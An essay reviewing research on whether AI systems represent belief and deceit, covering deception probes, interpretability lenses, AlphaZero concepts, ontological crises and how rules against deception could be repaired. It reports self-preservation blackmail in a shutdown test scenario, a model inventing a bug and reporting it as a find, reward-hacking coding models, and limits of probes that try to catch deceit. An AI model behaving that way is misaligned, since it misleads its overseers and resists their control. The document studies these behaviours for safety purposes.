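Researchers usually test whether a language model can track people's beliefs by giving it a short story in which someone misses an event. For example, a barista fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while her back is turned. A model that tracks only the milk will wrongly predict that the barista thinks the jug holds almond milk.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on the internal activations of two 7-billion-parameter models as they read stories in which a character's beliefs could differ from the facts. The probes could predict whether a statement was true according to the character and, separately, whether it was true in the story. When the researchers pushed the activations along the directions the probes had found, the models' answers about beliefs changed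 markedly. This is evidence that the models use the information, whereas the probes alone show only that it is present. Both models are small and long out of date.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a larger model, Llama-3-70B, answers questions about what characters in a story believe. In each story, two characters each change the state of an object, and each may or may not see what the other does. As the model processes the story, it forms internal tags that record which character, object and state belong together. When asked what one character believes, it uses these tags to look back to the right state. If one character can see the other, the model forms another tag linking the two, which lets it use what the other character did when it answers about the observer.

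The model's use of tags has some of the structure of belief, because its answer depends on what a character could have seen and not just on what is true. Belief is a working concept for the model in a limited sense, since it uses the tags to predict what the character thinks. It is less clear that the tags are specific to belief, because a model could use much the same method to remember which character owns which car. The stories are also short and follow templates, and they don't test the other half of the concept, in which a belief combines with a desire to produce an action.

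### Reading a model's unspoken words

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, is meant to detect concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may never say. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which change to the model's internal state would make it more likely to produce that token then or later, on average over a thousand texts. The lens gives a ranked list of tokens when applied to a state in the middle of the network.

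When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the lens reading of its internal state, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the spider component of that state with the ant component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time, which shows that the model was using these concepts to reach its answers.

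A model can use a concept for some tasks and not others. When researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" inside a model as it processed a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. The network evidently holds the same fact in more than one form, and the form that the lens detects guides only some tasks.

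#### Words about deceit

The lens also showed words about minds and motives. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that reads emails about an executive's affair and then learns that the executive plans to shut it down. The lens showed "leverage" and "threatening" before the model had written anything. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, failed to find a bug in some software, then decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" as the model made this decision, before it had written any such word.

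The assistant didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 ordinary runs, so these words shouldn't be read as intentions. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" as the assistant read the emails. When the researchers removed the components for words of this kind, the model almost stopped remarking that the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. "Leverage" had been present all along, so the word showed that the model recognised an opportunity, but not that it intended to take it.

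The best evidence that a concept close to deceit guides behaviour comes from a training experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They took transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 at work, added a question inviting it to reflect, and trained it to give answers grounded in ethical principles. They then tested it without the question. In 27 cases where an agent had invented a software bug, the model had to write a progress report, and a grader scored the report's dishonesty from 0 to 1. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. It also made words such as "honestly" and "truth" more prominent in the lens, and when the researchers removed the components for 176 such words, the score rose back to 0.22. Removing the same components from the original model made no difference.

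Here the model seems to use the concepts to choose what to say. But the 176 words also included "ethical" and "reflection", so the experiment can't separate a concept of honesty from a more general tendency to think about ethics. In a second test, where a model had secret instructions to mislead users, removing a similar set of words reversed only part of the improvement.

#### What the lens can't show

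The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. "Buyer", "sound" and "cracked" might all appear with no indication of who believes what. Deceit depends on those relations, because the negotiator has to represent the building as cracked and the buyer as thinking it sound. The same three words would also fit an honest negotiator who was about to correct the buyer.

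The lens is also poorly suited to finding alien concepts, because every entry in its list comes from the vocabulary of human text. The components it can identify account for at most about a tenth of the variation in the model's internal states. When Gurnee and colleagues examined features outside its reach, they found mostly grammar and bookkeeping. But such features could also include a category for which people have no word, and the lens wouldn't reveal it.

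Whether mental concepts apply to the model itself is an even harder question. Removing the most active lens components made several Claude models describe their own experience in a flatter, more mechanical way. It had the same effect on their descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone who had been out of touch for a long time. This suggests that the models use some of the same machinery to describe themselves and people. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have any experience to describe.

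### Probes for deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that, unlike the lens, was designed to detect deceit. The researchers tested it on Llama-3.3-70B.

The researchers trained their main probe on pairs of examples. In each pair, the user tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one example and a dishonest person in the other. The researchers insert the same true sentence as the model's reply in both, such as a statement that the blue whale is the largest animal. The probe learns the direction in the model's internal activations that separates the two cases. To score a new reply, the researchers average the activations' positions along this direction over the whole reply.

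None of the probe's training examples contains actual deception, so it had to generalise considerably in the tests. In one test, the model acts as a stock trader, trades on a tip about a secret merger, and reports to its manager. In another, it follows instructions to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous science. When one deceptive and one honest reply were picked at random from the same test, the probe scored the deceptive reply higher between 96 and 99.9 per cent of the time. With a threshold that only 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies exceed, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive replies.

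When deception is rare, even a probe with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can produce mostly false alarms. If one reply in a thousand were deceptive, then out of 100,000 replies the probe would catch about 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

The probe often flagged honest replies in the test scenarios, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think it may respond partly to whether a situation has to do with deception. A system needs only a modelled concept of deceit to recognise such a situation. The result also depends heavily on which layer of the network the probe reads. When the researchers moved it two layers further in, it caught almost none of the deceptive replies in the trading tests at the same threshold, although its scores still separated deceptive replies from honest ones fairly well.

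All this depends on correct labels, which are hard to get. Another model, GPT-4o, graded most of the replies, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that Llama's deceptions are usually obvious from the full transcript. The later *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of detecting lies on harder cases, using more than 70,000 lies and honest replies from four models. These methods consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially where the transcript alone doesn't reveal whether the model lied.

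Gurnee and colleagues tested stronger models in their work on Claude, though with the lens instead of a trained probe. They examined a model that other researchers had trained in two steps, first on documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks and then with rewards in coding environments, where it learned to cheat. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" as the model began its reply, while a version without this training showed essentially none. But the words already appeared after the training on documents, before the model had received any reward, so they may reflect what it had read about cheating as much as any plan to cheat.

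#### Whether deceit must leave a trace

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) gives a reason to expect that a probe could find signs of deception in a model's internal representations. A model could learn to answer "no" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But to deceive only when it won't be caught, and to keep its story consistent, it probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it.

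The first half of this is convincing, since a negotiator has to know about the crack to reliably keep the conversation away from it. The second half is less certain, because a negotiator that only searched for conversations likely to end in a signature could avoid mentioning the crack without representing this as concealment.

FAR.AI's researchers report that when they used reinforcement learning to train models on tasks with checkable answers, the models showed surprisingly little tendency to evade probes. They suggest that the models' existing representations are hard to change because the models use them for so much else. This is modest evidence that concepts learned from human text can survive further training. The experiments didn't cover training that takes a system far beyond human ability, and the team says that how well probes generalise is under-explored.

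### Why human text complicates all of this

Language models learn from human writing, and to predict the text of a detective story they have to keep track of which characters know about the murder. A model that represents belief may therefore have learned the concept from that writing, so finding it there is weak evidence that any capable learner would develop it.

The vision models in Huh and colleagues' study aren't entirely free of human influence, since people chose what to photograph. Comparing several language models doesn't remove that influence either, because they learn from many of the same human-written texts and might agree with one another for that reason.

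However, this confound weakens only positive findings. If a language model predicted people well but had no variable for belief, that would count heavily against the argument that predicting people requires one. The studies of belief and deceit could have contradicted the argument but did not, so they support it, though only in its weaker form. Testing the stronger claim, that learners would find these concepts without our help, requires systems that have never learned from people.

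### What AlphaZero found in chess

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess using only the rules and games against itself, and became far stronger than any human. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes to detect human chess concepts in its network. They found many, including which side had more material and how safe the king was, and these became easier to detect as AlphaZero's training went on. This is still among the clearest cases of a superhuman system arriving at human concepts by itself.

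Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. They began with positions where AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, and found directions in its internal activations that separated the two. They then applied two filters:

- The concept had to be new. They kept directions that helped to describe AlphaZero's games more than human ones.
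- It had to be teachable. They trained a weaker network on example positions and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other positions that used the same concept.

Finally, four grandmasters tried some of the surviving examples, studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

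AlphaZero therefore had human concepts as well as others, and experts could learn some of the others from examples. This looks more like a refinement of human concepts than a replacement for them. But the second filter removed any concept that another network couldn't learn from examples, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught. The study also had only four players, and a player could score higher by finding better moves without grouping positions as AlphaZero does.

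#### Why chess says little about minds

In chess both players see the whole board, so neither can have a false belief about where the pieces are. AlphaZero also evaluates its moves against strong replies, so a move gets little credit for setting a trap that works only if the opponent overlooks something. It can play superbly without modeling what the other player has noticed or is trying to do.

King safety matters in chess because of the rules, which are the same whoever is playing. In Yudkowsky's terms, it is close to the predictive end of the gradient, with electrons and diamonds. Poker would be a better test of whether an AI keeps the human concept of belief, because a player has to consider what the others can infer about her cards. But even poker requires only a small part of what people mean by belief.

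### Agents that learn about other agents

A few experiments bear more directly on the question because their networks learned about other agents without any human data. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, an early example, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict how simple artificial agents would move around a grid. The agents could see only part of the grid, and sometimes an object that an agent wanted changed places while out of its sight. The network learned to predict that the agent would head for the object's old location, much as a child who passes a false-belief test expects someone to look for a toy where she left it.

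The network was not trained on stories, so it can't have copied this from people. But its designers trained it to predict agents' behaviour, and they gave it one component for an agent's lasting character and another for its current state of mind. The agents themselves had goals and limited sight, so the data contained a pattern of belief and desire. The experiment shows that a learner can find such a pattern when it is in the data and the task calls for it. It is weaker evidence that a learner with a less constrained design would make the same divisions.

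Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?*, studied agents whose training included no explicit prediction task. The agents earned rewards for spreading out to cover several landmarks, so each did better if it avoided the ones that others were heading for. A simple probe could predict from one agent's internal activations which landmark another agent would end up covering.

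The argument from predicting peers would lead us to expect this result, but the agents may just have memorised each other's habits. They had developed fixed preferences for particular landmarks during training, and they coped less well with unfamiliar partners. If one agent always goes left, the others need only remember that. A variable for a partner's goal should also work for a partner with different habits. Both experiments are small by current standards, and neither involved deceit. They are better evidence for a basic notion of goals, and in the first experiment a basic notion of belief, than for the full human concepts.

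### Olah's conjecture

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped establish research on the insides of neural networks, has conjectured that AI systems become harder to understand as they surpass human ability. According to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (2019), Olah expects very simple models to be easy to understand and somewhat better ones to be harder, because their concepts are confused mixtures. He expects models to become easier to understand again as they approach human level and acquire the crisp concepts that people use. Beyond that point, he expects their concepts to become increasingly alien.

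If he is right, the success of today's probes and lenses may be a poor guide to later systems, because today's systems would be near the point where human concepts explain them best. Chess is well suited to testing this because a single training run can take a network from beginner to far beyond the world champion. Researchers could save copies of the network during training and measure what share of each copy's move choices human concepts can explain. The conjecture predicts that this share will rise until the network plays about as well as a strong human and then fall. If the share stayed level or kept rising, that would be evidence against the conjecture.

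Probes alone wouldn't show whether a chess network still relies on human concepts, because it might keep a readable count of material long after other considerations had come to decide its moves. Researchers would have to change the human concepts inside the network, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the concepts of spiders and ants, and see how often the move changes. As the network gets stronger, they could also record what fraction of its new concepts fail Schut and colleagues' test of transfer to other learners. A growing fraction would support Olah's view.

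Existing results don't show legibility declining as models become more capable. Gurnee and colleagues' exchanges succeeded 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three Claude models, and 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. That fits a rise in legibility followed by a plateau, but three models are too few to establish a curve, and an educated person could answer the questions used. AlphaZero is well past human level and still has readable human concepts, which counts against a sudden loss of legibility but is compatible with a gradual one.

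The corresponding test for belief and intention would use a bargaining or bluffing game that networks could learn from the rules alone and eventually play better than people. Researchers would check whether a variable representing what an opponent believes became clearer as the network improved, and whether that variable still determined the network's moves after the network had surpassed the best human players.

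## What happens to goals and rules stated in terms of belief and deceit

Suppose the owner of the office building tells the negotiator never to cause a buyer to have a false belief. The negotiator can apply this rule as long as its model of the buyer includes her beliefs. If a later version replaces beliefs with other variables that predict buyers' behavior better, it can't follow the rule until it can restate the rule in terms of those variables.

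### A goal that no longer fits the model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc studied this problem for agents with a *utility function*, which scores every state in the agent's model of the world. In one of his examples, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent then has an ontological crisis, because its goal doesn't determine which of the new states are good.

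Designers could avoid the crisis by scoring the agent only on what its sensors report, since the set of possible reports stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what the agent does to the world, and sensor reports are only a proxy for that. A rule telling the negotiator to receive as few complaints as possible would have the same flaw.

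De Blanc's own procedure keeps the old utility function and builds a map from the new states back to the old ones. The map can be uncertain. For each new state *s*, it gives a probability to each old state *o*, and the new score is the average of the old scores:

U_new(*s*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*) × U_old(*o*), summed over all the old states.

He tries to choose a map that lets each model stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the result back should give an answer close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will sense.

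He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of de Blanc's search program matched the cells as follows:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
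|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each with a probability of about one half |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new right end therefore scores 1 and every other cell scores 0, as most people would expect. A different goal gives a less obvious result. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third cell, next to the right end, the new fourth cell would score 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, although nobody decided that the middle cell was half as good.

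De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones, and his program settled on different maps from different starting points. He checks the result against intuition, but even in the corridor example he accepts that another reading is possible with some stretching, in which the agent is one step from the right end because the corridor is longer than it thought. In a discussion titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why he used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, to compare models. He doesn't explain this choice in the paper, and another measure might produce a different map.

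The corridor example is also an easy case. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, notes that people usually illustrate these crises with examples where what humans would want is fairly obvious. It is much less obvious what should happen to a rule about belief.

### When belief becomes credence

A better model of the buyer might replace her beliefs with credences. Philosophers already argue about how the two are related. Jackson (2020), in *The relationship between belief and credence*, describes a *threshold view*, on which believing something just means having a high enough credence in it. It is hard to choose a threshold that doesn't look arbitrary.

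Suppose the system counts a credence of 0.95 or more as belief. The rule against causing false beliefs would then allow the negotiator to raise a buyer's credence in the false claim that the foundations are sound from 0.05 to 0.94, so that she goes from nearly certain they are cracked to nearly certain they are sound. But the rule would forbid raising her credence from 0.94 to 0.951, a change she would hardly notice.

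The rule also forbids a lot of honest conversation. Suppose a buyer asks a hundred separate questions about the building, and the negotiator is 99 per cent sure of each answer. If its errors are independent, the probability that every answer is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

So if she accepts the answers, it has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one false belief, however careful it is. Even stating the odds correctly can break the rule. If someone explains that a lottery has a hundred tickets and one winner, every listener will be 99 per cent confident that ticket 37 will lose. If ticket 37 wins, the explanation has caused a false belief.

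The buyer, too, can believe each answer without believing that they are all correct. Her credence in each of the hundred answers is 0.99, which meets the threshold for belief, but her credence that all of them are correct is 0.37, which doesn't. Jackson describes the same puzzle for an author who believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that some are probably wrong. Under the rule, whether the buyer has a false belief can therefore depend on how the system divides up what she thinks. If one answer is false, she has a false belief about that answer but none about the answers as a whole.

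De Blanc's procedure would probably not produce a sharp threshold for belief. It would compare how the buyer acts at each credence with how a believer and a non-believer act in the old model. A credence of 0.93 might then count as belief with probability one half. But the rule forbids ever causing a false belief, and the procedure doesn't determine whether the system may cause a state that counts as one with probability one half.

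### Three ways to repair the rule

The system could keep the threshold and accept the odd cases, penalise every shift in the buyer's credence away from the truth in proportion to the size of the shift, or consider the rule's purpose.

To compare them, suppose that a survey costs the buyer £10,000 and would certainly reveal the crack, and that buying a cracked building would cost her £200,000. A survey is then worth paying for if she thinks the chance of a crack is more than 5 per cent. Suppose also that the rule was meant to protect her decision about the survey. The three repairs disagree about three different buyers:

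| Her credence that the foundations are sound | Keep the threshold | Penalise movement | Protect her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The negotiator's remarks raise it from 0.90 to 0.96 | Forbidden | Penalty of 0.06 | Forbidden, because she drops the survey |
| The remarks raise it from 0.05 to 0.94 | Allowed | Penalty of 0.89 | Allowed, because she still orders the survey |
| It is already 0.97, and the negotiator says nothing about the crack | Allowed | No penalty | Forbidden, because she skips a survey she needs |

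Applying the threshold gives the same result as protecting her decision in the first two cases only because of the prices. If a survey cost £2,000, it would be worth buying whenever the chance of a crack was above 1 per cent. The first buyer would still order one at 4 per cent, so the threshold would rule out remarks that did her no harm. Jackson notes that some philosophers let the threshold for belief vary with the stakes, which would help here. But then a change in the price of surveys could change what the buyer believes.

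#### Measuring movement

Penalising movement in a hearer's credences fits the proposal in *Lying, risk and accuracy* (Krauss 2017). Krauss replaces the usual requirement that a liar believes her statement is false with the requirement that she expects to put the hearer at risk of less accurate credences. But philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy, and Krauss relies only on the widely accepted point that a credence is more accurate the closer it is to the truth. That point doesn't determine how much worse one movement is than another.

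If the penalty is the plain difference in a buyer's credence that there is no crack, it is 0.89 for moving one buyer from 0.05 to 0.94 and only 0.039 for moving another from 0.96 to 0.999. If it is the number of bits by which the truth has become more surprising to the buyer, it is about 4.0 for the first and 5.3 for the second. The ranking reverses because the second buyer's credence in the crack has fallen by a factor of forty, from 0.04 to 0.001.

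The system also has to decide how to combine a remark's effects on different beliefs. The negotiator's remarks taught the buyer three truths, about the roof, the fire inspection and the tenants. If movements towards the truth cancel movements away from it, the negotiator can offset one misleading impression with a long list of accurate trivia. If they don't cancel, almost any informative remark is penalised, because it will probably make someone more confident of some falsehood. Averaging is also a problem, because the prosecutor's investigation brings the judge closer to the truth on average but still produces 30 wrongful convictions.

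The philosopher Brian Skyrms used a narrower test. As *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* explains, he counted a signal as deceptive when the sender benefits from it and it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state or raises it for a false one. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects that some perfectly cooperative communication also passes this test. Suppose a surveyor and a buyer agree on a form with three boxes because it saves them both time. A building with a slightly damp cellar goes in the top box with the faultless ones, so the buyer becomes more confident that it is faultless. The surveyor gains from using the form, but nobody would say that he has exploited the buyer.

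#### Asking what the rule was for

Krauss cares about accuracy because people need accurate credences to act in ways that tend to satisfy their desires. This supports the third repair and explains why a small shift in credence just before a decision can matter more than a large shift that affects no decision.

But rules rarely have a single purpose. The owner may have wanted to avoid lawsuits, and then it matters most whether the buyer could prove anything. A regulator might want people to be able to rely on what AI systems tell them. Given that purpose, the remarks to the second buyer are a serious breach even though she still ordered her survey, because the negotiator tried to talk her out of a well-founded suspicion. The purposes also refer to relying, trusting and deciding, so a system that has changed its concept of belief may have to reinterpret those words too.

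The third repair is still the most promising for cases that nobody foresaw, but it gives the system the most discretion. An auditor with a record of the buyer's credences could check whether the system had respected a threshold, but she could check whether it had respected the purpose only if she agreed with it about what the purpose was.

### Whether there has to be a crisis

De Blanc's agent replaces its model with another one. An agent would never do that if its designers wrote its goal and its *prior* (the probabilities it starts with) in a single ontology, because every hypothesis it could consider would already be in that ontology's terms. New evidence would either leave it increasingly confused or lead it to model the new facts in those terms, and in both cases its goal would still apply.

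A rule against causing false beliefs may no longer do what its designers intended. Suppose an agent can describe people only by what they believe. On one view Jackson describes, a credence of 0.96 is just a belief that the probability is 0.96, so the agent could still represent credences. The buyer believes there is a 96 per cent probability that the foundations are sound, which may be correct given the little she has heard. If so, the agent hasn't caused a false belief, even though she buys a cracked building.

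Present AI systems differ from both kinds of agent, because nobody writes their goals as scores for the states of a model. A language model learns from examples and instructions in ordinary words. It constantly has to apply what it learned to new situations, and a change in its concepts may be just one more of these. If it has generalised well through many small changes, we have some reason to expect it to keep doing so. Engineers, for example, kept using the word "heat" when physicists changed their account of it.

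This makes a sudden crisis less likely, but a gradual change would be harder to notice. If a system's goal became meaningless overnight, the system would probably behave so oddly that its owner would switch it off, although parts of it might keep pursuing their own smaller tasks. A goal that closely resembles the old one is more dangerous. An AI negotiator whose concept of deceit had shifted slightly would behave well in every familiar kind of sale, and people might discover the difference only after it had signed many contracts.

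### Finding what the old terms referred to

People want their goals to actually be met, so a system that only convinces them of this has failed. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that it is hard even to define what meeting those goals would mean, because people value latent variables in their own models of the world. His example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't settle for believing that they are. An AI that uses her model of the world to help her will predict badly, but a better model won't contain any ghosts to help.

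Wentworth's problem is to tell which variables in a person's model of the world correspond to something real, and to what. Most of what people value is more like trees, which even an alien could recognise as a repeated pattern in the world, than like ghosts, which don't exist. But if the eliminative materialists are right, beliefs don't exist either, and a rule about belief refers to nothing real.

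*Rescuing the utility function*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, recommends that when a goal refers to X and X turns out to consist of Y, Y should by default take X's place in the goal. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The entry recommends that they conclude heat was this motion all along and go on valuing it, rather than despair that there is no such thing as heat.

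This is advice about what to value, and no discovery in physics could prove it. Arbital acknowledges that an agent that stopped caring about warmth would be as consistent as one that kept caring. So a system that had dropped the rule about false beliefs might find nothing wrong with its new goal. The argument for a rescue has to persuade an agent that is still undecided.

Some rescues are more complicated. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers along with the heat of a fire, they would have to decide which of the two physical properties they cared about, or whether they cared about both. If they had come to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good, Arbital suggests going back to the feelings they had before they adopted the mistaken theory, rather than looking for whatever in modern physics most resembles the fluid.

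#### Belief

If belief turns out to consist of credence, the default is easy to apply. Arbital suggests imagining how someone would think if she had always known the new facts. Someone who grew up talking about credences would probably never have said "don't cause false beliefs". She might have said "don't make people more confident of things that aren't so", which is close to penalising movement in credence.

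But the concept of belief may depend on human needs, much as calling both chillies and fires hot depends on human senses. Jackson reports an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Someone steals your phone from a room that held only Jake and Barbara. If you know only that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones, your credence that Jake took it should be about 0.91. Buchak holds that you still shouldn't believe he took it, because you have no evidence about him in particular. She also argues that people need belief, and not just high credence, for praise and blame. Others think belief mainly serves to simplify reasoning, by letting people ignore small possibilities.

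So the rule could refer to at least two things instead of belief. One is the buyer's credence that the foundations are sound, and the other is whether she still takes the possibility of a crack seriously. A true statistic about local buildings might raise her credence to 0.97 while she still wonders about this building. A friendly chat about the roof might barely change her credence but make her stop thinking about the foundations. A good revision of the rule would have to cover both, and the second seems closer to what she complained about.

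If the owner had adopted the rule because he thought beliefs were sentences stored in the brain, and neuroscientists found no such sentences, the caloric case would be the better guide. People minded being misled long before anyone had a theory about brains, so he could go back to their reasons for minding it rather than look for the nearest thing to a stored sentence.

#### Intention

Now suppose the rule is never to act with the intention of misleading a buyer. The part of intention that concerns purpose can be preserved with a test from Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it would make some other action at least as good as the one the agent chose. If the buyer were guaranteed to think the foundations sound whatever she heard, the negotiator would lose nothing by handing over the engineer's report, so by this test it intended her to have the false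 belief.

The behavioural version of the test can give a different answer. A negotiator might only search for conversations likely to end in a signature, with no variable for what the buyer thinks. In its own terms, it then intends only the signature, so it complies with the rule. But it fails the behavioural test if it would stop avoiding the subject of the foundations once the buyer's opinion couldn't change. Someone has to choose between these readings, as with the two kinds of heat. The behavioural test is better for this rule, because otherwise a system could comply by having a cruder model of its customers.

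Commitment is harder to preserve, since a system that keeps recalculating its best action may never settle on a plan. This hardly matters for a rule against misleading people, since a buyer is no better off if the system misled her without planning to. It matters more when the owner asks whether the negotiator intends to close the sale by March, because he wants to know whether he can book the movers. A penalty clause for late completion would give him some of the same assurance, although it isn't a mental state.

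### Options that people could not have imagined

All these repairs assume that people can tell whether a new case is the kind of thing they wanted to forbid. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection, Conitzer argues that this assumption would fail for an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. He assumes that it is technically possible to make the AI do what people want, as defined by their own concepts, but worries that it would have options that we couldn't have imagined and that don't fit those concepts well.

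Humans can't give an example of an option that humans couldn't think of, so Conitzer reverses the roles and writes imaginary memoirs of people who serve ants. In the first memoir, the people spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants, because those are the tasks ants understand. The people never develop science, so they can do nothing when a disease destroys the colonies.

Giving the people more freedom creates other problems. In one memoir they get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants. In another they may only pass on information, and they can't explain infectious disease to an ant. In a third they may act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise, so they can lead infected ants away from the colony but aren't allowed to develop a fungicide.

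The last memoir comes close to addressing the purpose of the rule. In it, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies what the ants would want if they understood what people understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like to travel near the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the choice would be very different from ants.

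De Blanc's procedure doesn't help here, because it assumes that the agent has the same actions and sensors in both models. He leaves open what to do when these change. In the corridor example, this would be like the agent finding a door. The old goal ranks places in the corridor, and nothing in the old model corresponds to being outside.

The anteater farms are the most worrying case for rules about deceit. The ants have no concept of a farm, so they have no false beliefs about farms. The people haven't lied to them and have hidden nothing an ant could have understood. A rule against causing false beliefs would permit the whole scheme, and so would a penalty for moving beliefs away from the truth.

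Conitzer discusses several limits of the analogy. An AI might surpass every human, yet people could still understand its plans with enough time and help. He finds it hard to be confident of this, and mentions that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics a century after its development. He finds it more realistic that an AI could be vastly superior in some respects, such as speed or engineering, while its general understanding remained inferior to ours in others. Ordinary methods of instruction might be quite suitable for such a system.

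Rules about deceit also have an advantage over rules about bridges or diseases. They concern what happens in a human mind, so people can ask what the buyer ended up thinking, however strange the method. Suppose the negotiator discovers that the buyer will be less likely to ask about foundations if she reads certain unrelated news stories in a certain order over six months, and it arranges for her to see them. It has told her nothing about the building, and her credence that there is a crack may not have changed, so neither the threshold nor the penalty on movement would catch the scheme. But someone can explain it to her in a few sentences, and she can say whether she objects. The owner can then extend the rule to cover it, much as courts extend old laws to new kinds of fraud. Conitzer's argument is strongest for schemes that can't be explained to her in this way.
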